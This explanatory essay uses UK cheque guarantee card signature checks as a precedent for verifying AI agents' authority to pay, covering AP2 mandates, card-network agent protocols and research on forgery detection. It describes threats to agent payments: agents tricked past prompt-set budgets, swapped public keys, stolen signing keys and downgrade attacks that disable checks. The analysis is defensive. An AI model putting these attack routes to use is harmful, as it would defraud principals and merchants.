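# Signature checks on guaranteed cheques as a precedent for verifying AI agents' authority to pay and to contract

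## How a guaranteed cheque was accepted, and what an AI agent presents instead

A cheque guarantee card was a plastic card that British banks issued to personal customers for use with a chequebook. A cheque is only an instruction to the customer's bank, so a shop that takes one from a stranger may learn days later that the account is empty. The card moved most of that risk to the bank, which promised to pay the cheque up to a limit marked on the card if the shop met a short set of conditions. The UK's banks ran a common scheme of this kind from 1969 to 2011. It depended on shop staff comparing the signature the customer had just written on the cheque with the one on the card.

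Merchants now have a similar decision to make about AI agents. An agent here is an AI system that places orders, pays or signs contracts for a person or organisation, its principal. Whoever deals with the agent, such as a merchant, a bank or the other party to a contract, is the verifier, and needs to be able to tell whether the principal authorised what the agent is doing. The cheque scheme is a natural precedent because ordinary cashiers made a comparable check for four decades, and there is a record of how that check failed.

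### One cheque at the till

Suppose a customer in 2008 buys a £42 drill from a hardware shop that still takes cheques. Her cheque guarantee card has a £50 limit. She writes the date, the shop's name and the amount on a cheque, and signs it while the cashier watches. The cashier compares her signature with the one on the signature panel on the back of the card. He checks that the cheque and the card carry the same name and sort code (the number that identifies a bank branch), that the cheque has today's date, that the card has not expired and that £42 is within the limit. Then he writes the card number on the back of the cheque, and she leaves with the drill. The shop pays the cheque into its bank, which collects the money from hers. She cannot stop the cheque, and her bank has to pay it.

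The formal rules appear in the Payments Council's *Review of the UK Domestic Cheque Guarantee Card Scheme* (2009), the work of the body that then set strategy for UK payments. In any single transaction the bank guaranteed one cheque, from one of its own chequebooks, for up to £50, or up to £100 or £250 if the card's hologram showed that figure. The conditions were these:

- The account did not belong to a limited company.
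- The cheque carried the same customer name as the card and, where printed, the same sort code.
- The date on the cheque was the actual date of issue.
- The account holder signed the cheque in the presence of the payee, before the card expired, and within the UK, the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man or Gibraltar, or at a UK customs post elsewhere.
- The payee wrote the card number on the back, unless the scheme's governing body had agreed to something else beforehand.
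- Nobody had altered or defaced the card.
- Where the customer was cashing a cheque, she cashed no more than one a day, the cashier cancelled that day's square on a page at the back of the chequebook, and the cheque reached the bank for collection within three working days.

A breach of any of these conditions voided the guarantee. The list requires the account holder to sign in front of the payee but does not tell the cashier to compare signatures, even though that was how a cashier could tell that the person at the counter was the account holder. *The Prevention of Cheque and Credit Card Fraud* (Levi, Bissell and Richardson, 1991), a study for the Home Office, described the signature panel as the main feature on the card that shop staff could use to validate a customer's instruction.

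The cashier compared the signature on the cheque with the one on the customer's own card, which served as the reference (the trusted record), rather than with a specimen held by the bank. The conditions did not require the shop to contact the bank at all, so the check was quick and cheap, and it worked in a shop with no telephone. But the customer carried both the cheques and the signature used to verify them, so a thief who got hold of both had a signature to copy.

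The first card appeared in October 1965, but accounts of it differ. The Payments Council says it guaranteed cheques of up to £30, while Levi and colleagues describe a National Provincial Bank card for drawing £20 in cash at the bank's branches. The common scheme followed in July 1969, and its cards shared design features so that shop staff could recognise any member's card. The limit rose to £50 in 1977, and the scheme added £100 and £250 limits in 1989.

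By 2008 the scheme was shrinking fast. The Payments Council estimated that customers wrote 95 million guaranteed cheques that year, a third fewer than in 2007 and 70% fewer than five years earlier, mainly because supermarkets, petrol stations and high street chains had stopped taking cheques. About a third of the remaining guaranteed cheques paid for goods in shops. The rest went on things such as bills, tradesmen, clubs, vets and school payments. About 59.9 million cards still carried the guarantee, but more than nine in ten of them were also debit cards, which most shops preferred. The scheme closed on 30 June 2011.

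### What the comparison could not test

Suppose the customer is ill and sends her brother to the shop with her chequebook, her card and her full permission. He cannot meet the conditions, because the account holder has to sign. If he signs his own name, the signatures differ and the cashier should refuse the cheque. If he imitates her signature well enough, the cashier accepts the cheque, but would accept a thief's imitation just as readily. The scheme tested whether the signer was the account holder and had no way to test whether she had authorised somebody else.

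Like the brother, an AI agent is never the account holder, so a check that only establishes identity either shuts it out or pushes it into impersonating its principal, for example by typing in the principal's password and card number.

Computer security has separate words for the two things. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use "authentication" for confirming who someone is and "authorization" for determining what that identity may do. They define authenticated delegation as instructing an AI system to do a task in such a way that third parties can verify three things:

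- the entity they are dealing with is an AI agent;
- it is acting on behalf of a specific human user;
- it has the permissions it needs for the specific actions it takes.

The authorisation must also be cryptographically linked to the digital identity of the person who gave it. South and colleagues would accept an email account as that identity, as well as stronger forms of identification. They are firmer about where limits should be enforced. For a flight booking, they would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit than have the user paste card details into the agent's prompt and tell it to keep to a budget. A budget set in the prompt holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody tricks it.

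A verifier's work therefore breaks down into four questions, which apply to cheques and agents alike:

1. Is the reference genuine?
2. Does the signature match it?
3. Is the act within the authority given?
4. Is it what the principal wanted?

The cashier selling the drill had to answer the first two questions by eye. The question of authority barely arose, because the £50 limit capped the bank's promise and did not restrict what the customer could spend. She had chosen the drill herself and written the amount by hand, so there was little need to ask what she wanted. When an agent does the choosing, a verifier can no longer infer the customer's wishes or the agent's authority from the fact that the right person signed.

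### Keys and digital signatures

AI agents usually use a digital signature instead of an ink one. Software generates a pair of very large numbers, called keys. The owner keeps the secret key private and can give the public key to anyone. To sign a document, software computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the document changes, and then combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the document, the signature and the public key can run a calculation to check whether they match.

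A toy example shows how this can work. Suppose the public key is the two numbers 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the hash of an order is 4. To sign the order, the owner raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is good. If someone has altered the order so that its hash is 5, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. With numbers this small, an outsider could work out the secret key in a minute, because 33 is 3 times 11 and the 7 follows from that. Real keys are long enough to make this impractical, and many systems now use a different kind of arithmetic that still pairs a secret key with a public one.

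A digital signature differs from a handwritten one in two ways that matter here. The match is exact, so nobody has to judge whether two signatures look alike. It also covers the content of the document, whereas a handwritten signature looks much the same on every cheque and still matches if someone changes the amount. One professional fraudster told Levi and colleagues that he found correction fluid hard to apply without discolouring the cheque, and preferred to add a few thousand pounds to the front of the sum.

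A digital signature proves only that something with access to the secret key signed this exact document. It does not prove that the key belongs to the person the verifier has in mind, or that this person understood what they were signing.

### Roles and mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of rules for applying such signatures to purchases by agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says the protocol is needed because payment systems are built on the assumption that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, which is false when an agent makes the purchase.

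The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles. One company may play several of them, or even all five.

| Role | Job in a purchase | Nearest counterpart at the till |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, assembles the order and presents the principal's authorisation | None |
| Trusted surface | Shows the principal what they are about to authorise, and obtains consent | The counter where the customer wrote and signed the cheque |
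| Merchant | Signs the final order and checks that the agent may buy these items | The shop |
| Credential provider | Checks that the agent may use this card or account, and supplies a payment credential for the purchase | The bank that issued the card |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the credential covers this order, and processes the payment | The shop's bank |

The trusted surface is typically a screen in a wallet, a browser or the agent provider's own app. It must not contain a language model, because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. For the same reason, every check the specification assigns to a role must run in deterministic code, which gives the same answer every time, even if a language model handles the rest of that role's conversation.

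The agent presents a mandate, a signed digital record of what the principal has authorised. There are two types. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, where there is one, the card network. Because the two are separate, each firm sees only the information it needs. Both contain the hash of the same merchant-signed order, which stops anyone from attaching the payment to a different order.

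Each type has a closed and an open form. A closed mandate approves one specific purchase. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase that software can test, such as a maximum price or a list of allowed payees. It also contains the agent's public key, so that only that agent can use it.

When the principal is present, the process resembles the cheque quite closely. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent fills a cart, the merchant signs the order, and the trusted surface displays it. The principal approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both closed mandates. The agent then only delivers them. As with the drill, the principal sees the final price before signing.

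An absent principal can't see the final price, so they approve open mandates in advance. Later the agent finds something that seems to fit, signs the closed mandates with its own secret key, and presents the open and closed versions together. A verifier can then follow a chain from the principal's approval, through the agent's key, to this particular order. The cheque scheme had nothing like this chain. The brother would have needed its equivalent at the counter, a note from his sister that the cashier could test, with his name and what he was allowed to buy.

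The signature at the start of the chain need not be the principal's own. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In the first, an outside issuer gives the principal a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with the credential's key. A merchant that trusts the issuer can then deal with any agent the principal chooses. In the second, the agent provider obtains consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. This is simpler to set up, but each merchant has to decide which providers it trusts, and it has only the provider's word that a particular human agreed. The link to a specific user is therefore weaker than the link to a set of permissions, two of the items on the list in South and colleagues. AP2 does not settle whether a merchant should deal only with agents it recognises, and its documentation leaves that question to the shopping protocol that runs around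 it.

### Buying one printer

In the example used from here on, a principal authorises an agent to buy one printer for at most £200 by Friday, then goes offline. Before anyone can sign that instruction, the agent has to turn it into constraints.

"One printer" becomes a line-items constraint, which consists of a quantity and a list of acceptable product identifiers. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only one other constraint, which restricts the merchants the agent may use. A line-items constraint can't include a description like "any decent printer", so the agent has to pick out, say, three models, and the principal approves a list of those three.

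"At most £200" is easier to express. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has an amount-range constraint, which here would set a maximum of 20,000 pence. AP2's own sample similarly has a cap of 200 dollars and a purchase at 199.

"By Friday" becomes the payment deadline, though the principal may have meant delivery by Friday. A printer that the agent pays for on Friday might arrive the following Wednesday. None of the constraints defined in version 0.2 covers delivery, although the protocol allows others to define new ones.

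On Wednesday the agent finds one of the three models for £179. The merchant signs the order, and the agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for it. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider's software checks the signature on the open mandate against the public key of the principal, or of the agent's provider. It then checks the signature on the closed mandate against the agent's public key, which is contained in the open one. It confirms that the price of 17,900 pence is within the limit of 20,000 and that Wednesday is before the deadline, and it releases a payment token for this purchase.

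The merchant receives the token along with the open and closed checkout mandates. Its software checks the signatures in the same way, confirms that the hash matches the order the merchant signed, and checks that the printer is on the approved list. It does not have to check the £200 cap, because the payment side does that. The payment processor checks that the payment matches the order and then processes it. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

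If the printer had cost £205, the credential provider would have had to refuse and return a receipt with an error. If a verifier's software does not recognise a constraint, the verifier must treat it as failed. Under AP2, the merchant or the credential provider can then return an error that brings the principal back to approve the closed mandates in person.

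## Checking that the reference can be trusted

When the credential provider checked the printer order, its software compared the signature on the open mandate with a public key and found a match. That result is only as reliable as the provider's reason for believing the key is the right one. The cashier selling the drill had the same problem, because he compared the signature on the cheque with the one on a card the customer had just handed him. If a thief had signed that card that morning, the two signatures would have matched.

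### How thieves supplied their own signature

Thieves had several ways of doing this. Levi and colleagues describe fraudsters who washed the signature panel with detergent or another chemical and then signed it in their own handwriting, so they didn't have to imitate the cardholder's signature. Card makers responded with a panel that showed the word VOID or INVALID if anyone tried to erase the ink.

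Other fraudsters pasted a new strip over the old one. Manufacturers made an added strip easier to spot by setting the original flush with the card and printing fine lines on either side of it. But a cashier had to feel the card to be sure, and few staff asked customers to take their cheque guarantee cards out of clear plastic wallets. Credit cards were less exposed because staff had to handle them to process the payment.

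Staff could be careless about the reference signature even when they noticed a problem with it. One of the researchers had a card on which the signature had almost worn away, and he used it in shops that had recently taken part in a fraud training programme. Staff commented on the faint signature only twice, both times in the same shop. When he asked what to do, they told him to sign again on top of it.

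A thief who stole a new card in the post didn't need to alter anything, because the card arrived unsigned. According to a Post Office database, about 160,000 credit cards went missing in 1990. Not all of these were stolen, since 30% went missing because of a wrong or inadequate address. Cheque guarantee cards had the same weakness until their owners signed them.

False applications were even harder to detect at the till. A fraudster applied for a card in an invented name or someone else's, and if the application succeeded, the bank sent out a genuine card for the fraudster to sign, so even a careful cashier would find nothing wrong with it. One card issuer told Levi and colleagues that up to 30% of its new applications in a recent month had been fraudulent. CIFAS, a system through which lenders shared details of fraud, identified 6,991 fraudulent applications in 1990, over 1,000 of which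 used the identity of an innocent person.

Issuers could do more about this than shops. In France and Belgium, customers collected their cards from the bank and had to show identification. Barclaycard used secure delivery for only some cards, and cut postal theft from 45% to 25% of its losses. Other safeguards were mostly not enforced. When Levi received a renewed travel card with no spending limit, he deliberately did not return the slip confirming its arrival. Two months later he used the card to buy a full-fare ticket to New York, and nobody queried the purchase.

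Card makers were also considering laser-engraving the customer's signature into the panel, so that the bearer would never write the reference. Public keys in AP2 work more like this engraved signature than like the blank strip.

### Who vouches for a key in AP2

Anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim that the public one belongs to somebody else. In the earlier toy example, the public key was 33 and 3. An impostor could make a new pair, with 55 and 3 as the public key and 27 as the secret key, and tell the merchant that this public key is the principal's. For an order whose hash is 4, the impostor's signature is 49. The merchant raises 49 to the power of 3, which gives 117,649, and divides by 55. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature passes, but the check doesn't show whether the key belongs to the principal.

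To avoid this, a verifier starts from a key it already has reason to trust and works towards the one on the order. AP2 offers two starting points.

One basis for trust is a credential from an outside issuer. Suppose the principal's bank puts a digital payment credential in the principal's wallet app. The bank signs the credential, which contains a public key, and the wallet holds the matching secret key. When the principal approves the open mandates, the wallet signs them with that secret key. A verifier that trusts the bank can check the bank's signature on the credential, then use the public key in it to check the wallet's signature on the mandates. In AP2's sample, the credential discloses only the last four digits of the card, a code for the card network and an identifier for the credential itself. The verifier can therefore trace the mandates to a card account without learning the principal's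 name, which a printer shop usually doesn't need.

Here the bank decides whose key to add. AP2 doesn't cover how credentials are issued, so a fraudster who persuades the bank to load someone else's card onto the fraudster's own phone gets a genuine credential, and everything signed with it will pass the signature check. This is the same kind of fraud as the false application, and the merchant is no more likely to notice it than the cashier was.

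The other starting point is the verifier's own list of agent providers it trusts to sign mandates. Once a provider is on the list, it can sign for any of its users. AP2 requires the provider to keep the agent from accessing the signing key, or using it without going through the trusted surface. A verifier cannot tell from the signature whether the provider has done so.

Both routes put the agent's public key in the open mandate. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires this as a defence against attackers who reuse a mandate. The agent itself presents this reference to the merchant, much as the customer presented her card. But the wallet or the provider has signed the mandate, so the agent can't replace the key without invalidating the signature.

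The weak point comes earlier, before anyone signs, when the agent assembles the contents of the open mandate. A person approving a printer purchase on a screen cannot tell the right public key from a wrong one. If malicious software on the agent's side replaced the key at this stage, the principal's approval would cover the attacker's key. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, lists 48 threats to the protocol, including agent keys of unanchored origin, weak key generation, and theft of the user's, the agent's or the merchant's secret key from a compromised machine.

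### Recognising the agent rather than the principal

Many merchants' websites try to keep out unwanted bots, and a shopping agent can look much like one. In October 2025, Visa and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which is meant to help merchants tell the difference.

An approved agent digitally signs the requests it sends to the merchant's site. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant's system rebuilds the signed text from parts of the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa vets agents against standards of trust and reliability, and that each approved agent receives its own key. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* states that merchants look up the public keys in a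 directory that Visa operates. Visa therefore controls which keys a merchant will accept.

A valid signature shows that the request came from a particular approved agent and that nobody changed the signed parts in transit. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* says in its project description that merchants can also verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". The agent's signature alone can't establish that, because it would still be valid if an approved agent tried to buy a printer that nobody had asked for. The agent also sends information about the consumer and the payment, which may help a merchant recognise an existing customer, but an agent's statement about its principal is weaker evidence than something the principal signed.

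Mastercard's Agent Pay includes a similar check. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* gives validation steps for both companies' schemes, which Cloudflare can carry out for a merchant. The steps include checking that the request is recent and that it has a valid tag, which shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

Both schemes build on Web Bot Auth, a set of draft internet standards for signing automated requests. In the drafts, a bot's operator publishes the bot's public keys in a directory on the operator's website, and the bot's requests can point to that address. A valid signature then ties the request to whoever controls the website. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, so merchants still have to decide which operators to trust. The card networks' vetting gives them one way to decide.

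| Scheme | Who decides which keys count | What a valid signature establishes |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 with a user credential | The issuer, such as the principal's bank | Someone using this credential approved the mandate |
| AP2 with a trusted provider | Each verifier, through its list of providers | The provider vouches that a user approved the mandate |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | The request came from this approved agent |
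| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard | The request came from an agent Mastercard recognises |
| Web Bot Auth alone | Whoever controls the operator's website | The request came from this operator's software |

A merchant could reasonably use Visa's or Mastercard's check when the agent arrives and AP2's when it wants to buy. But each scheme has its own keys and its own rules for trusting them, so the merchant would have to handle two sets. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, warns of incompatible payment models for AI, each with its own meanings, security and integration work. Cheque guarantee cards shared design features partly to spare shop staff this kind of trouble.

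By late 2026 the card networks had got further than AP2, although much of their work was still testing. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reported in October that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live and expected to double that number within months. In November Visa extended its Agentic Ready programme, in which companies test payments by agents, to businesses that accept cards. More than 85 companies joined in Europe, according to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026). Another 50 or more joined in Asia-Pacific, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026). Companies in both regions are testing, among other things, how to recognise a trusted agent.

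These counts of partners don't measure how many merchants check signatures or how many purchases depend on them. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected the agent business to remain "very small" next to the rest of Visa's through 2027. In July Mastercard cited a research estimate that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, but that figure covers agents in general, not Agent Pay specifically. The reach of Web Bot Auth is harder to measure because operators can publish keys without enrolling with a central body. Aviv and colleagues found no public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they built their own test system.

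### What an attacker gains from each key

The damage from a stolen key depends on the key's place in the chain. A thief who takes the agent's key and the open mandates for the printer can sign an order only within the mandates' terms, which allow one of three printer models, for £200 at most, before the deadline. A thief with the key in the principal's wallet can do more damage by signing new open mandates, on any terms, against that principal's account. A thief with the provider's signing key can do far more damage still by making mandates in the name of any of the provider's users, which every verifier that lists the provider will accept until someone cancels the key.

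The cheque scheme had no exact equivalent of a stolen provider key. Thieves could steal cards from the post in bulk, but each card gave access to only one account. Levi and colleagues put the average loss on a credit card stolen this way at about £1,000. The closest equivalent to a stolen provider key would have been a machine that produced genuine cards for any customer of the bank.

Aviv and colleagues rate eight threats as high. The theft of a signing key isn't one of them, largely because of how they score. They average a conventional severity score and a score for features specific to agents, such as autonomy and the use of tools, both out of 10, then multiply the result by 0.97. A threat is high if it scores 7.0 or more. Even one with the maximum conventional score of 10 therefore needs at least 4.5 for the agent features, and key theft gets zero by default for two of the ten features.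 The ranking is useful for finding what is new about agents, but it isn't a reason for merchants to worry less about keys.

One of the eight demonstrations shows how a shared credential provider can fail without losing a key. A payments platform runs a single provider for many merchants but doesn't keep their data properly apart. The attacker, a small merchant with a legitimate account, wants the payment tokens of a rival's customers. The platform always signs under its own identity, so no one can tell from the signatures which merchant's data shaped the outcome.

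An attacker can also try to avoid the key check. Levi and colleagues report that French criminals stamped on chip cards to break them, because shops then entered the details by hand, with far weaker controls. AP2 has to allow for merchants that don't support it, and one of its error messages can prompt an agent to return to an ordinary checkout. Aviv and colleagues give a rating of high to an attack in which a mismatch between the two sides' software silently switches off AP2's checks. A merchant that accepts mandates needs to treat a purchase that arrives without one as an ordinary online order, with the usual fraud checks, not as an order from a trusted agent.

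### Checking the keys on the printer order

Suppose the agent that found the £179 printer comes from a provider that signs mandates with its own key. The merchant has to establish whose key signed the order, who vouches for that key, and where the private key is kept.

Software can answer the first of these by following the signatures back from the order to the provider's public key. It also has to confirm that the provider uses this key to sign mandates. Aviv and colleagues include the case where a system accepts a key meant for one role for another.

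The merchant checks who vouches for the provider by looking for the provider's key on its own list or on one its payment company maintains, since AP2 lets a merchant delegate its checks. The list has to reach the merchant by a route the agent doesn't control. If the merchant's software fetched the key from a link in the agent's message, the agent would be supplying the reference for its own check, as the researcher did when the shop told him to sign his card again. A valid Visa signature on the same request would also show that Visa had vetted the agent, but it wouldn't make up for a provider missing from the list.

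The order doesn't show where the provider keeps its secret key, so the merchant or its payment company has to ask before adding the provider to the list. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* recommends hardware-backed key management, in which a dedicated device signs with the key and never releases it. This makes the key much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the software that sends requests to the device can still obtain signatures. The merchant therefore also needs to know what can request a signature, and whether the language model can. A small shop is unlikely to investigate this for one printer and will probably rely on its payment company's list. The payment company may be accepting the same provider's key for thousands of shops, so it has much more reason to inspect the provider's systems or pay an auditor to do it.

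## Comparing the signature with the reference

A cashier holding a genuine card still had to decide whether the person who had signed it had also signed the cheque. As signature panels became harder to wash or replace, thieves put more effort into copying the signature well enough for shops to accept it. Levi and colleagues reported in 1991 that very few card and cheque frauds were detected because of a poor signature.

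Shop staff either could not tell a copy from a genuine signature or did not look. With AI agents, a computer can compare digital signatures exactly, which deals with the first problem, but a merchant's software can still skip the comparison.

### How well people judge signatures

People are most likely to spot a forgery when they know some of the signatures may be false and have time to study them. *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (Kam, Gummadidala and colleagues, 2001) reports the first controlled test of this kind to compare lay people with forensic document examiners, who assess disputed handwriting for the courts. Participants compared six genuine signatures by one person with six unknown ones, without knowing how many of these were false.

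Lay people accepted a false signature in 6.47% of cases, and examiners in 0.49%. Both groups rejected genuine signatures more often, lay people in 26.1% of cases and examiners in 7.05%. The lay participants worked under three cash incentive schemes, and the choice of scheme made no significant difference.

The lay people caught most of the forgeries but also doubted about a quarter of the genuine signatures, and no shop could question that many honest customers. A cashier who was more lenient to avoid offending people would let more forgeries through. Cashiers also had only one specimen to compare against, while the participants had six.

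Untrained people can also be too ready to see a match. In an earlier test by Kam and colleagues, *Writer identification by professional document examiners* (1997), participants matched handwritten documents by their writers. The lay participants wrongly matched 38.3% of the documents, compared with 6.5% for the professionals.

Good copies make the task much harder. Kazmierczyk and Turner (2021), in *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)*, collected ten signatures from each of 100 people and scanned them. The experimenter then traced signatures on a graphics tablet and tidied up the tracings, taking about six minutes for each. At least a week later, each participant looked at a random mixture of scans and tracings of their own signature and said which were genuine. They were right 57.6% of the time, compared with about 50%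 for guessing, and only one person got all ten right.

Most of these participants had no specimen to compare the images with. Sixteen of them repeated the test with a specimen beside them, and their average score rose from 60% to 69%, although six did worse. Kazmierczyk and Turner point out that Found and colleagues reported a similar figure in 1999, with lay people classifying 57.1% of signatures correctly. Participants in that study could also answer that they were unsure, so the other 42.9% includes unsure answers as well as mistakes.

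A thief at a till had to sign freehand while the cashier watched, and couldn't spend six minutes tidying up the signature, so an attentive cashier would probably have done better than 57% against most thieves. How much better would have depended partly on how complex the customer's signature was. Scurich, Angel and colleagues (2024), in *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability*, tested 45 examiners and 101 novices. The examiners did better than the novices on signatures of medium and high complexity but not on simple ones, so training doesn't seem to help much with a simple signature.

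Examiners' error rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Error rate statement* (2024), from ASFDE, an association of examiners, gives overall rates between 0% and 3.4% in studies of signatures. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of examiners when it appeared, used no signatures, only longer handwriting samples, mostly about half a page. Its 86 examiners made 100 comparisons each. For each one, they could say that the known writer definitely or probably wrote the sample, or definitely or probably did not, or they could reach no conclusion. They declared a definite match in 3.1% of comparisons where the writers were different, and definitely ruled out the known writer in 1.1% of those where the writer was the same.

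Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected to the 3.1% error rate, which represents 114 definite false matches in 3,713 comparisons. That total includes comparisons on which examiners reached no conclusion. Excluding these leaves 3,166 comparisons and raises the error rate to 3.6%. Kukucka also counted wrong "probably" answers as errors, which raised the rate to 8.2%, or 9.1% among examiners who completed every comparison.

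In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin and colleagues answered that no single error rate describes an examiner's performance, that examiners deliberately distinguish between definite and probable conclusions, and that participants could not choose which comparisons to complete. They also corrected Kukucka's 8.2% to 9.3%. Their original paper supports the correction, since it reports that 7.9% of the 3,713 comparisons ended in a definite or probable false match. That is about 293 comparisons, and 293 out of 3,166 is 9.3%.

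An expert witness can tell a court how sure they are, so it is reasonable to report the definite and probable answers separately. But a cashier has to accept or refuse the cheque however unsure he is, so Kukucka's way of counting is closer to what a shop would want to know.

### Whether a photograph is easier to check

Banks and the police hoped that photographs on cards would help, since staff could compare a face at a glance. Psychologists at the University of Westminster tested the idea in supermarkets. In the test, 44 students went shopping with credit cards that had genuine signatures and a photograph, Times Higher Education reported. Some cards had a recent photograph of the student or one showing the student with a changed appearance. Others showed a different person, who might or might not look similar. Cashiers accepted half of the fraudulent cards and refused many of the genuine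 ones.

*British Study Claims That Photo Credit Cards Don't Work* (1996), a news item that circulated online, reports that cashiers accepted 64% of the cards that showed someone similar to the student and 35% of those that showed someone completely different. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain all of these errors, because HDIAC's *Face recognition security contexts super recognizers and sophisticated fraud* describes the cashiers as motivated and used to checking photo cards.

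People can miss more mismatches when they also have to check other details on the card. Robertson and Burton (2020), in *Checking ID-cards for the sale of restricted goods*, showed people pictures of customers buying alcohol, each with an identity card. Participants had to check that the face matched and that the customer was at least 18. Eighteen students who worked as cashiers accepted 34% of the cards that showed a legal age but the wrong face, and 18 students with no such experience accepted 55%. People who see the same pairs of faces without a card usually get between 10% and 18% wrong.

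Robertson and Burton suggest that once people see that the age is correct, they expect the rest of the card to be correct too. Participants who said they checked the age first accepted 52% of these cards, compared with 26% for those who checked the face first. The cashier selling the drill may have faced a similar problem. A stolen card and chequebook would have had the right name, sort code and expiry date, and each correct detail gave him a reason to expect a good signature.

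Experience doesn't reliably help. The cashiers who had been in the job longest did no better than the others. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found that passport officers were no better than the general population at a standard face-matching task. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to length of service or training.

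However, Levi and Handley (1998) reported that fraud had fallen substantially on Royal Bank of Scotland cards with engraved photographs and signatures. In New Zealand, an 18-month trial of photo cards also reduced fraud, though not by enough to cover the cost. These results don't necessarily contradict the supermarket test. Thieves may have avoided photo cards while other cards were easy to get, which would reduce fraud even if cashiers got no better at comparing faces. Engraving also stopped thieves from tampering with the signature.

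### Whether shop staff looked

People who take part in an experiment usually know they are supposed to look for fakes, but Levi and colleagues tested staff who had not been told. Over six months, they often deliberately altered their own signatures when paying by card. In many cases, particularly in restaurants, staff hardly watched them sign and only glanced at the card. Several colleagues had used their wives' cards with completely different signatures, and one of those cards stated the holder's gender. The researchers still thought British shops were far more careful than those in the United States, France and Spain.

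In late 1990 APACS, the British banks' payments association, ran a fraud awareness scheme at the Arndale Centre, a large shopping centre in Manchester. More than 100 shops took part in the training, which described the cards' security features and listed possible signs of fraud, such as signatures that did not match and very slow, deliberate signing.

APACS commissioned surveys of staff before and after the scheme. The share of cashiers who thought cheque fraud was a very serious problem rose from 49% to 69%, and 78% agreed that it should be easy to catch fraudsters by following procedures. But the surveys measured what staff knew and believed, not whether they caught anyone.

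One of the researchers then went shopping in six of the stores with the worn card described earlier. He printed his name instead of signing as usual and took unusually long over it, both of which were warning signs on the list. Nobody gave the signatures more than a quick look, objected to the difference or rang the helpline. Six stores is a small sample, and he went at the busiest times, but those were also when a thief could most easily go unnoticed.

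A local newspaper in Australia found much the same thing nearly twenty years later. The Pakenham Officer Star News (2010) visited stores to see whether staff looked at the signature on a credit card. Staff did so in two of five major stores, and in one of six stores in nearby Cranbourne.

Cashiers had reasons not to check signatures. The work was dull and badly paid, many staff left before training could have much effect, and managers wanted short queues. Examining a customer's signature closely could seem rude, and some staff feared that a fraudster would turn violent. According to Webb, in *Preventing plastic card fraud in the UK*, the banks recognised that making shop staff responsible for spotting misuse could expose them to intimidation. The banks responded mainly by requiring their own approval for many more card payments.

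Some shops did far better than others. Retailers accepted an average of 50 fraudulent cheques for every stolen card they recovered. The best chain accepted two per card and recovered 365 cards, while the worst accepted 411 per card and recovered only 11. Even two large chains in a similar line of business accepted 24 and 268 cheques per card.

These differences are too large to be explained by individual cashiers' skill at judging handwriting. Levi and colleagues thought they almost certainly reflected management attitudes that spread to the staff. A recovered card doesn't always mean someone noticed a bad signature, since staff also caught people through lists of stolen cards and telephone checks. The figures are therefore better evidence of how seriously each chain took the whole procedure than of how well its staff compared signatures.

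### What careful checking would have cost

If every cashier had examined every signature, most of the people they challenged would have been honest. One retail chain found that about 8 in every 10,000 cheques it accepted in a year were stolen. If, to take illustrative rates, a careful cashier caught half of the thieves and wrongly challenged 5% of honest customers, he would stop 4 thieves and about 500 honest people in every 10,000 customers. Fewer than one challenge in a hundred would be justified.

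The assumed 5% is lower than the rates at which participants rejected genuine signatures in Kam and colleagues' test. A cashier who made this error as often as the forensic examiners did would wrongly suspect about 700 of the 10,000 customers, and one who made it as often as the lay participants did would wrongly suspect about 2,600.

A cashier might therefore challenge dozens of customers without finding a thief, and conclude that the check was a waste of time. Robertson and Burton cite evidence that people miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are uncommon, and warn that their experiment may underestimate how often fraud would succeed in a real shop.

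A thief ran a small risk of capture with each cheque, and that risk accumulated. On average, about one card was recovered for every 50 fraudulent cheques. If each cheque therefore carried a 2% chance of capture, independent of the others, the chance of passing ten cheques without being caught was 0.98^10, or about 82%.

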